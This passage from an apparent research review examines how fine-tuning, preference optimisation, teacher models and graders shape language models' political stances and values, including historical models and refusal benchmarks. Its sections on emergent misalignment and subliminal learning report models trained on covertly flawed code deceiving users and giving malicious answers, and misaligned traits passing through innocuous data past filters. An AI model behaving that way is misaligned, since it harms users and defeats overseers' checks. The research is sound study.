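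The two answers in a preference pair usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so rewarding one over the other does little to change the model's stance. This resembles the mathematical result that a constant reward leaves the reference model unchanged, except that the reference here is the SFT model, not the base model. Preference optimisation on such data therefore preserves the values that SFT added.

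To see what happens when the answers do differ in stance, the researchers built their own preference data. They took 9,453 prompts and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. They applied both to the Llama model that had learned from WildChat, with these results for immigration:

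| Algorithm | Rise in support when the data prefers support | Rise in opposition when the data prefers opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |

DPO had an even larger effect on abortion, raising support by 0.84 with one version of the data and opposition by 0.90 with the other. The neutral share fell by about 0.85 both times, so nearly all the model's answers on abortion must have been neutral after SFT. DPO on a few thousand pairs can shift such answers to firm support or firm opposition, depending on how the pairs are labelled.

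PPO is less reliably stable than the table suggests. With the same data, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 in the Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca. The effect of preference data therefore depends on the opinions in the data, the algorithm, and what the model learned in SFT.

Skipping preference optimisation, as Nous Research did for its larger Hermes 3 models, removes less influence than a developer who wants to add no values might expect. In these experiments, most of the change in stance happened during SFT. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the balance could be different in larger ones, though some evidence suggests it isn't. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compared SFT-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with the finished models and found very similar scores across a range of safety tests. But those tests did not measure political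 stances, and other companies' models may behave differently.

### Mixing opinions in known proportions

WildChat and Alpaca contain whatever opinions their users and teacher models expressed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions directly. From Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, they selected multiple-choice questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This gave 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

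The researchers reworded half the questions in each set 25 ways to make training data, and kept the other half for testing. They paired each reworded question with the usual answer of one group or the other. The first group's share of these answers, p, ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, giving eleven mixtures.

They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths. One path was SFT alone. The others followed SFT with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a path had several stages, the earlier ones normally used a balanced mixture and only the last used the mixture under test.

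Liu and colleagues measured the outcome with an agreement score. If a model chooses the first group's usual answer on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, the score is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often, which is a form of even-handedness. Answers that match neither group do not count. The amplification score compares this with the mixture in the data:

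Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p when p is above 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p is below 0.5.

A positive amplification score means that the model leans further than its data. For example, after SFT on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, an amplification of 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14. When college graduates supplied 80% of the answers in the education data, Llama gave their answer 97% of the time.

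On questions covered by the training data, amplification appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. After SFT alone, it averaged between 13 and 17 points. Mixing in general-knowledge questions reduced the amplification only slightly, even at five for every opinion question. At that ratio, one example in six still expressed an opinion, a much larger share than in OLMo 3's SFT data.

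Part of the amplification comes from the score, which counts only the option a model rates most probable. If a model learned the 60/40 mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, its top choice would always be Democratic and its agreement score would be 1, even though answers drawn at random from its probabilities would split about 60/40. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller on every path and dropped most after SFT, but it didn't disappear. It mostly disappeared when they trained the models to write out their reasoning before choosing, though these models still learned the imbalance and leaned about as far as their data.

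### Questions outside the training data

The lean also spread to questions the researchers kept out of training. Averaged over the mixtures, models were 9 to 26 points away from equal agreement on these questions, compared with 30 to 37 points on the questions covered in training. The lean grew with the imbalance in the data until one group supplied about 70% of the answers and then levelled off.

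Refusal filtering can remove nearly every example on a subject. If a political lean spreads between subjects, a model trained on no examples about legalising drugs could still pick up a stance on it from answers about taxation or policing. Removing the examples would then not preserve the base model's original stance.

But the models answered by giving an option's number, and a preference for certain numbers might explain some of this result. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so that more Democratic answers in training led to less agreement with Democrats. Someone with a settled opinion would choose the same answer in either order, so the models had at least partly learned to prefer certain numbers. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the usual evangelical answer had the higher number, so a preference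 for high numbers could look like agreement with evangelicals.

The order of the options also affected ordinary instruction-tuned models, so this is partly a general problem with giving surveys to language models. Even so, the study is good evidence that an imbalance in training data carries over to the options a model selects, but weaker evidence that the model has acquired a political outlook. Bhatia and colleagues avoid the problem by judging free-form answers, and their finding that different datasets lead to different stances makes the broader conclusion more credible.

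The survey format also prevents any test of non-interference. Before training, the three base models chose the first option on about 95% or more of the questions, regardless of its content. The researchers reasonably decided that these answers were not evidence of the models' values, so they had no baseline for measuring what training added.

### Balanced data does not always restore balance

A developer who finds that a model leans one way might try to correct the lean with balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this on eleven versions of Llama that ranged from almost never agreeing with Democrats to almost always agreeing. They trained each version further on every mixture of answers, and later repeated the experiment with the other two models. The table compares the paths on this test and on amplification.

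| Training path | Amplification on covered questions, in points | Starting leans that no final mixture could undo, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13 to 17 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14 to 18 | 2 at most |
| SFT, then GRPO | 1 to 15 | 2 at most |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | −6 to 18 | 0 to 7 |

Only a second round of SFT reliably corrected the lean. A mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers brought the model back to equal agreement, however strong its original lean. SFT compares a model only with the data, so a model that has learned to favour Republicans has a high loss on the Democratic answers.

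DPO works differently, and its formula explains why balanced data leaves a lean in place. Let a measure how much the Democratic answer has gained on the Republican one since DPO began. The loss is −log σ(a) for a pair that prefers the Democratic answer and −log σ(−a) for a pair that prefers the Republican one, where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). If half the pairs prefer each answer, the average loss is

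−½ log σ(a) − ½ log σ(−a).

The loss is lowest at a = 0, when neither answer has gained on the other, so the best outcome is for the model to stay where it started. In the experiment, DPO needed about 70% Democratic preferences to bring the version of Llama trained only on Republican answers close to balance.

GRPO has a different weakness, which is that it can reinforce only answers the model produces. It scores each answer against the average of its group, which had eight answers in this study. If all eight are the Republican option, they earn nearly the same reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The fully Republican version of Llama still sided with Republicans after GRPO, even when the reward favoured the Democratic answer every time.

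A developer can use balanced data at every later stage and still release a model that keeps its original lean. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO amplified a lean the least, but was usually the worst at removing one that was already there.

A model's training history can matter even after its answers have changed. The researchers took Llama models that now sided with Democrats and reversed half the change from the final stage of training. This flipped 59% of the Democratic answers to Republican ones in models that had sided with Republicans after their first stage, but only 1% in models that had sided with Democrats from the start. The result bears on Hartford's hope of a clean foundation to which anyone can add an alignment later, because two models that give similar answers can respond very differently to further changes if one has an older lean.

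### Leans carried by mathematics answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can pass its lean to another through data that contains no opinions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and WinoGrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to). They trained three smaller models, called students, on the answers.

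On average, the students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. On the survey questions covered by the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 points and the students' by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model, so the students inherited 2% to 9% of the gap. The effect was small, but it appeared with all three tests, all three pairs of groups and all five teacher training paths.

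The teachers' habit of choosing certain numbers could explain some of it. WinoGrande uses numbered options, and the teachers chose option 1 on 13% to 95% of its questions, although it was correct on 51%. A student could copy that habit and repeat it on the survey. But MMLU uses letters and the GSM8K answers were written out in full, so the habit cannot explain all of it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* likewise found that number sequences from a misaligned teacher can make a student misaligned.

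A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't catch such a lean, because a worked solution to an arithmetic problem contains no refusals, moralising or politics. The researchers deliberately gave their teachers strong leans and the students still moved by only a few points, so the results don't show that every mathematics dataset has a noticeable political effect. But a developer who trains on another model's answers can't assume that removing the opinions makes the data neutral.

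### Broad effects of narrow training

Survey answers are only a proxy for a model's values, which also affect its advice and how it acts when nobody has asked for an opinion. Fine-tuning can change this wider behaviour too, even when the data covers a single narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did.

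The effect was almost absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how far fine-tuning data can change behaviour. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model with no previous assistant training, so it does not require earlier alignment training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. When they controlled for answer length, they also found that most of the apparent quick recovery after a little further training, reported in earlier experiments, disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and warns that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

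None of this shows that refusal filtering itself makes a model malicious. Betley and colleagues compared their models with others that had learned to comply with harmful requests, and the compliant models did not show the same broad change. That is a point in favour of developers who remove refusals. The models trained on flawed code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones, so measuring their refusal rate would not have exposed the problem. A few bad answers in a large dataset are also unlikely to cause it, since one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe found the effect only when at least 75% of the examples contained flawed code.

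In another comparison, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Training on these pairs did not produce the broad misalignment. The assistant was deceiving the user in the original dataset but helping in this one. A filter that checks only the answers would miss that difference.

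## Values passed on by teacher models and graders

A developer who deletes refusals from a dataset usually leaves in everything else that another model contributed. That model may have been a teacher, which writes answers for a new model to imitate, or a grader, which rates the new model's own answers. A grader can also be a person, and a model used as a grader can be either a reward model (a model trained to score text) or a general-purpose chatbot told to act as a judge, like the one that scores Nous Research's RefusalBench.

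### Writing answers and rating them

A teacher model that writes the speech in favour of legalising all drugs might spend four paragraphs on prison numbers and none on personal liberty, refer to drug users as "people with a substance use disorder", and concede that overdoses could rise. These choices involve judgments about relevance, tone and fairness. A refusal filter doesn't remove them, because the speech does what the user asked, and a model trained on many such speeches will tend to make similar choices.

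A grader supplies no text, so it can only make some of the model's existing answers more common. But even a slight preference can have a large effect. When preference optimisation penalises moving away from the reference model with strength β, a reward advantage of g multiplies an answer's odds by exp(g/β).

Suppose a model writes two equally good speeches equally often, and the grader scores the one with a warning about addiction 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale, even though nobody told it to prefer warnings. If β is 0.1, the odds of the warning rise by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the share of speeches with the warning goes from 50% to 73%. If β is 0.05, the share goes to 88%.

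A grader's politics make no difference when both answers take the same side, as they usually did in the ordinary preference data that Bhatia and colleagues tested. The grader's politics matter more when the answers disagree, which is likely if a model with varied opinions generates them at the time of grading.

### An assistant made from text before 1931

Researchers who train models only on historical text have made the clearest attempts at non-interference. They want models that contain no information about later events, for instance to test how well a model can forecast them. These researchers regard modern values as contamination, just like modern facts, so they have a practical reason to keep both out of post-training.

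*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues decided against using ready-made instruction data to turn this base model into an assistant. They explain that such data would bring in modern knowledge, style and "expectations of what a chat assistant ought to be like".

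They began instead by fine-tuning the base model on instruction-response pairs made from historical books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. This taught talkie the form of a conversation but left it weak at following instructions. They then generated prompts to summarise documents, answer direct requests or carry on a conversation, and trained talkie with DPO on its own fresh answers. A modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the answers. The last stage was more supervised fine-tuning, on selected conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

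Even the historical stage of fine-tuning added values. Talkie's sources included etiquette manuals, such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *How to Behave and How to Amuse* (about 1895), and letter-writing manuals, which teach the proper way to address people of different rank. The pretraining corpus may well contain the same books, but they would be a tiny part of its 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on them gives more weight to writers who teach correct conduct, and less to novelists, reporters and pamphleteers.

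Levine and colleagues picked these books because their structure makes it easy to turn an entry into a question and an answer. But in historical texts that resemble a chat with an assistant, an authority is usually instructing a reader, so it would be hard to find examples that taught the format without also teaching some of the authority's attitude.

### What the modern judge changed

During the DPO stage, talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Levine and colleagues measured this on prompts they had kept out of training, but the judge was the same Claude model whose preferences talkie was trained to match. The rise therefore shows that talkie got better at producing answers that Claude rates highly, and a reader from 1930 might have rated them differently.

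Tests by another group suggest that talkie did become much more usable. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked several historical models to explain and date events from before their cutoffs. The talkie base model gave a fully correct answer for 2.9% of the events and the finished assistant for 34.5%. The judge was also a modern model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had selected the events by whether it could answer the questions itself. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours the parts of history that a modern model knows. In a separate test, where a program checked whether instructions were followed, the finished assistant followed only 22.6% under the strict criterion.

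Levine and colleagues admit that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. Numbered lists existed long before 1931, so Claude did not have to introduce the format, only to rate such answers more highly when talkie produced them.

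Other anachronisms came from the corpus. The smaller talkie model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get past a date filter when a library has recorded the wrong year or an old book has a modern introduction. Better transcription tools can make this worse, since Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts.

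Post-training may also have added a little knowledge from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues tested talkie on 1,025 later events. Under the more lenient criterion, the base model gave some correct information about 0.3% of them (about 3 events) and the assistant about 0.9% (about 9). The extra answers could come from facts picked up from Claude, or from facts already in the base model that became easier to draw out. The numbers are too small to tell which.

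Inherited values are harder to detect than leaked facts. A model that mentions the United Nations cannot have learned of it from text written before 1931, but a slightly more sympathetic attitude to servants or colonised peoples could have come from its corpus. Detecting the change would require a comparison with the base model. Levine and colleagues have released the base and post-trained versions, along with a "modern twin" that has the same architecture but was trained on web text. Researchers could put the same moral questions to all three and measure whether post-training moved talkie's answers towards those of its twin.

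Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use their historical base models as judges. This would remove Claude's preferences, but someone would still have to decide what the judge should reward. If a present-day researcher asks it to favour direct, helpful and concise answers, the training will still reflect a modern idea of what an assistant is for.

### Stricter attempts to preserve old judgments

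The makers of Ranke-4B, another family of historical models, promise to build chatbots while "minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining", according to project documentation quoted in *History LLMs*, a Hacker News discussion from December 2025. *history-llms*, SourcePulse's summary of the project, describes the same aim and gives scientific use as the reason. The makers want to study what people in the past thought, and values added in post-training would distort the evidence.

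How far they succeeded is less clear. In *History LLMs*, a blog post about the project and the wider field, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that they pretrain and fine-tune only on texts available before each cutoff. However, a Hacker News commenter who pointed readers to the project's technical notes summarised the chat training as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". A forum comment is weak evidence, and it leaves unclear whether GPT-5 wrote answers or only reworked old material. But if GPT-5 had any part in writing or choosing the answers, the fine-tuning data reflects some modern judgments even if every source document is old.

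Göttlich wrote in the same discussion, which iamwil (2025) opened, that the team checks during training whether the model learns facts from before the cutoff and none from after it. An equivalent test for values would be much harder to design because it would need opinions that nobody expressed before 1913, and most modern moral views had at least a few defenders by then.

Luo and colleagues went further in restricting what a modern model could contribute. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They argue that asking a modern model to imitate old prose isn't enough, because its habits of wording persist even when it avoids modern facts. They therefore required every answer in the fine-tuning data to draw its vocabulary from a historical source passage. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p, and A is a short list of grammatical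 words such as "the" and "thou", each word of the answer had to belong to

V(p) ∪ A.

A program discarded any answer that broke the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. This is far stricter than a refusal filter, but it controls only the words, not the claims made with them. "The law is above the king" and "The king is above the law" use the same words, so both would pass.

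A modern model still judged the candidate answers for quality and for whether they made sense on their own, and Luo and colleagues kept the 1,000 best. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction to fit each one, and people checked the results for modern knowledge. For a larger dataset of 287,860 pairs, TypewriterLM learned to write the instructions itself, but a modern model again chose which pairs to keep. A grader can favour some outlooks without writing any of the text, by rating some old passages as clearer or more useful than others.

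The restriction did not lower performance much on the tests Luo and colleagues ran. In head-to-head comparisons on 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, the version trained on the small dataset beat GPT-1900, a historical model fine-tuned on freely written modern answers, 46.5% of the time. The version trained on the large dataset won 42.0% of the time. A modern model judged these comparisons too, and GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters. The result is still encouraging for people who want non-interference, because it suggests that an assistant can learn to follow instructions without imitating unrestricted answers from a modern teacher.

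Luo and colleagues write that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model and would be hard to detect, because someone has to elicit particular answers from it and then judge them. A modern judge could introduce the same kind of bias into that test.

### The archive has a point of view as well

Even perfect post-training would leave a historical model with the outlook of its sources. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports a critique of talkie by the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack. They argue that its corpus of digitised English print almost exclusively represents the white male elite of the time. Manuscripts, oral traditions and most records of marginalised groups are missing, so the model presents the views of a narrow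 class, including racist and sexist views, as general historical reality.

Göttlich and colleagues report a similar warning from a workshop on such models. One speaker, Ahmad, pointed out that the models depend on which documents survived, which libraries digitised and which languages dominate, and so are "never neutral reconstructions of the past". For example, almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Harvard Library's collections.

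These criticisms use a different baseline from that of non-interference. A developer who wants to preserve the values of a corpus has to preserve its racism too. Polay, Farr and Jack instead want a model of 1930 to reflect people who had little access to print. Adding those people's views would make the model more representative, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give them.

According to Múlt-kor, talkie's makers responded to concerns after its release by adding Qwen3Guard, a safety model that warns users about potentially inappropriate answers. Qwen3Guard applies present-day standards, but it doesn't retrain talkie or replace its answers. A developer who wanted to preserve a model's learned values could reasonably prefer such a warning to more fine-tuning.

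### Graders trained to prefer the truth

The changes Levine and colleagues noticed in talkie were mainly stylistic. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) present evidence in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that graders can also have political leanings. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They then compared the scores that reward models gave to the two sides.

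Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The lean was stronger in the larger models, though these also differed in their training data. People's preferences mix many considerations, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, a goal that seems much less political.

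The researchers trained reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes on four datasets: FEVER, which contains facts from Wikipedia; SciQ, which contains science questions; TruthfulQA, which contains questions that tend to elicit false answers; and a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. Larger models usually showed a stronger left-leaning bias.

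One reply is that the lean isn't a bias. If more of the left-leaning statements rested on accurate claims, a grader that could detect truth should score them higher, and correcting the lean would make it less truthful. This is plausible for climate change, where one side's statements may contradict established science.

Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the truth datasets contained political material, so they searched the datasets for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the others had political content, including 35 examples about climate change in SciQ. They removed these examples before training, and the lean still appeared.

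The other possibility was a coincidence of wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word and appear to have a political preference. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that can use only runs of up to three words. It leaned similarly to the reward models on the generated facts, so wording may explain the result for that dataset, but its leanings on the other three datasets had no clear relation to theirs.

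Neither test shows whether the left-leaning statements were more accurate, but the differences between topics are weak evidence. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall effect of political leaning on the score and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the following effects by topic for the reward models trained on truth.

| Topic | Score of right-leaning statements minus score of left-leaning ones |
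|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

Respect for facts may account for some of the lean, but probably not for all of it. If it did, climate change should be near the top of the table, but the lean there is less than a third as large as on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about how to balance the interests of workers and employers. On the death penalty, the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements, and it would be odd to attribute that preference to accuracy.

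Pretraining is another likely source. The Pile, on which Pythia was trained, had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues measured. The statements could also be responsible, since GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written more convincing ones for the left. Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause.

The experiment dates from 2024 and tested reward models with at most 13 billion parameters, so we can't infer from it which way a current judge such as Claude leans, or how far. But it gives developers reason to check, because a grader trained for an apparently apolitical goal, on data with almost no politics in it, can still favor one political side.

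### Traits in data that seems unrelated

A reader could in principle find everything described so far by reading the answers closely. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a teacher can pass on a trait that a reader would not find. In the example from Anthropic's account of the research, the teacher was a model prompted to love owls. It produced only sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". When the researchers fine-tuned another model on these sequences, that model's preference for owls increased too.

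Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with other traits, including misalignment, and when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. Because the signal isn't in the meaning of the text, deleting every mention of a trait may not stop a student model from acquiring it.

There is an important condition, which is that the teacher and student must have similar base models. A simplified calculation shows why. Let both start from the same weights, and let fine-tuning change the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For some set of inputs, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights change by

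s = η JᵀJd.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs at all, even lists of numbers, therefore moves the student partly in the direction in which the teacher moved, unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs did not change. If the two models start from different weights, the same J no longer describes both of them and the guarantee disappears. The calculation covers a single step and a teacher made by fine-tuning, so it only partly explains the owl experiment, in which a prompt produced the trait.

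This condition helps some developers who filter out refusals. Hartford trained LLaMA on answers from ChatGPT, which has a different base model, so the hidden transfer should have been weak or absent. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on answers from the official assistant built on it has more reason to worry. Even then the transfer isn't certain, since in some later experiments it disappeared when researchers updated all of the student's weights instead of training a small added set, or when they changed the system prompt between training and testing.

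Some unnoticed transfer happens without a shared base model, however. Liu and colleagues passed on small political leans through mathematics answers to students of a different size from the teacher. *subliminal learning across models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports, with some caveats, that positive sentiment towards Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and Stalin transferred between model families through text that looked normal. Ordinary prose can hint at an attitude in many more ways than a list of numbers can, and any capable model may be able to pick up hints that are too faint for a filter to detect.

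A teacher's identity can spread in the same way. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on LessWrong, describes fine-tuning open models on answers that teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 1,000 everyday questions. Although the researchers removed every example that named a model or a laboratory, the students still often identified themselves as GPT or Claude. The post's explanation is that a model which learns to write like Claude also takes on the rest of Claude's character, much as a polite, well-organised style can lead a base model to write like a professional rather than a forum poster. If that is right, a developer could remove every refusal from Claude's answers and still train the new model to behave like Claude in other ways.

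## How models described as neutral answer contested requests

A model's refusal rate and the positions it takes when it answers need to be measured separately. Developers who call their models neutral or uncensored have mostly published only refusal rates.

A low refusal count does limit one kind of bias. If half of the requests come from each side of a dispute, and the model fulfils a share C of the total (with C at least one half), its fulfilment rates for the two sides can differ by no more than

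2 × (1 − C).

A model that fulfils 98% of requests can therefore favour one side by at most 4 percentage points, while one that fulfils 60% could favour it by up to 80.

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor describes a test in which members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models for material critical of governments and political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was one of five repressive governments, such as China's or Saudi Arabia's, as when it was one of five permissive ones, such as Japan's or Chile's. This imbalance is probably the best argument for removing refusals to make models more even-handed, since a model that never refused could not show it, though such a model could still criticize one government more harshly than another.

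### What RefusalBench counts

Teknium and colleagues built RefusalBench to evaluate Hermes 4. They listed 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 identifies the refusals, and each score is the average of five runs. Hermes 4 can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, and it has a separate score for each mode.

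| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

These models are from 2025 or earlier. Teknium and colleagues chose the categories because such models refuse requests in them, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it refused nine in ten requests from ordinary users.

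The score measures both compliance and refusal, because a model earns credit for refusing requests in three categories: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. If all the categories were the same size, these three would hold about 16 of the 166 prompts, so a model that fulfilled every request would score about 91 and one that refused every request about 9. Hermes 4's 57.1 could mean that it fulfilled 53% of the requests in the other 29 categories and refused everything in these three, or that it fulfilled 63% and refused nothing in these three. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored lower than a model that refused everything would under this assumption, so the three categories are probably smaller than average, or the model complied with some of their prompts. Nous Research released its evaluation samples along with the models, so anyone could calculate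 the compliance and refusal parts separately.

To choose the three exceptions, Teknium and colleagues had to decide which requests a good model should decline. Few people would object to their choices, but this is the same kind of moral judgment that they criticise in commercial models. The exceptions also fit poorly with the Hermes 3 report's argument that guardrails belong in the systems around a model. Nous Research has cited the RefusalBench score as a sign that its models are aligned to the user's values, yet in these three categories a model scores better by refusing the user's request.

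Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. SpeechMap, a volunteer-run project that tests whether models will help people write contentious speech, compared candidate judges when it replaced GPT-4o with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. On a sample with equal numbers of answers from each category, including the difficult evasive ones, most candidates agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. Across the full set of 569,000 answers, the new judge changed about 5% of the verdicts. The average score hardly moved, but one small Microsoft model gained more than 10 points and one Google model lost 8. A different judge could plausibly reverse the 5.8-point gap between Hermes 4 and Grok 4, but is unlikely to reverse the 46-point gap between Hermes 4 and GPT-5.

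### Hermes 4 at three sizes

The two smaller versions of Hermes 4 have RefusalBench scores too.

| Model | Base | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 | 42.2 | 23.4 |

With reasoning, the smallest Hermes 4 has the highest score by a wide margin. Small models may be easier to free from refusals, or Qwen3 may have less caution built into it than Llama, but the comparison can't separate these explanations because the 14B model differs from the other two in both size and base. Neither explanation predicts that the same model has the lowest score of the three without reasoning. Teknium and colleagues also trained it with a learning rate ten times that of the largest model, so each training step changed its weights more,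 and gave it an extra round of fine-tuning to stop it from reasoning for too long.

The two Llama versions belong to the same model family, and the smaller one scores only slightly higher. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes of Qwen3 on the same data with the same settings. Size would also confound any comparison of the three models' politics, because *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left when they answered a German voting-advice questionnaire.

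The bottom two rows are more informative because the two models have the same size and family but differ in their post-training. Hermes 4 scores 32 points higher than Alibaba's version with reasoning and 17 points higher without, so Nous Research's training evidently made a large difference to compliance. It did not improve instruction-following in general. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions, Hermes 4 14B scored 74.8 with reasoning, compared with 91.6 for Qwen3 14B.

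Turning on reasoning raised the RefusalBench score of every model that Teknium and colleagues tested in both modes. SpeechMap found a wider gap in xAI's Grok 4.20, which fulfilled 98.2% of requests with reasoning and 62.6% without. SpeechMap suggests that the reinforcement learning used to teach reasoning can disturb other behaviour, or that a developer may have tuned compliance in only one mode. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the gap in Hermes 4, because Teknium and colleagues describe only supervised fine-tuning for that model. Since compliance can differ this much between modes, a claim that a model is uncensored should specify whether reasoning was on.

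### Who wrote Hermes 4's training answers

Hermes 4 was trained on about 5 million samples, 3.5 million of which include written-out reasoning. The samples include a significant portion of the Hermes 3 data, and most of the rest are new and synthetic. Teknium and colleagues describe removing refusals from the Hermes 3 data but mention no such step for the new samples.

Their data generator, DataForge, starts with a passage from the web and has a model turn it into another kind of document, such as a news article into a debate transcript. A model then writes an instruction inspired by that document, and another model answers it. A judge model grades the answer, usually for coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, the system revises it until it passes, or discards it after a limited number of attempts.

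The judge always has different weights from the model that wrote the answer, because models tend to favour their own writing. This is sensible, but two different models can share a political lean. Hermes 4 was trained on the intermediate steps as well as the finished answers, so it learned to apply the judges' standards itself.

Teknium and colleagues don't name the models that wrote or graded the DataForge answers. They name DeepSeek's R1 and its update, R1-0528, as possible teachers for a set of programming tasks. They used Nous Research's own DeepHermes and unnamed larger models for a collection of reasoning puzzles. Programs checked much of the reasoning data against about a thousand task-specific tests. This leaves less room for opinion in the content, though not necessarily in the style.

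### One political question

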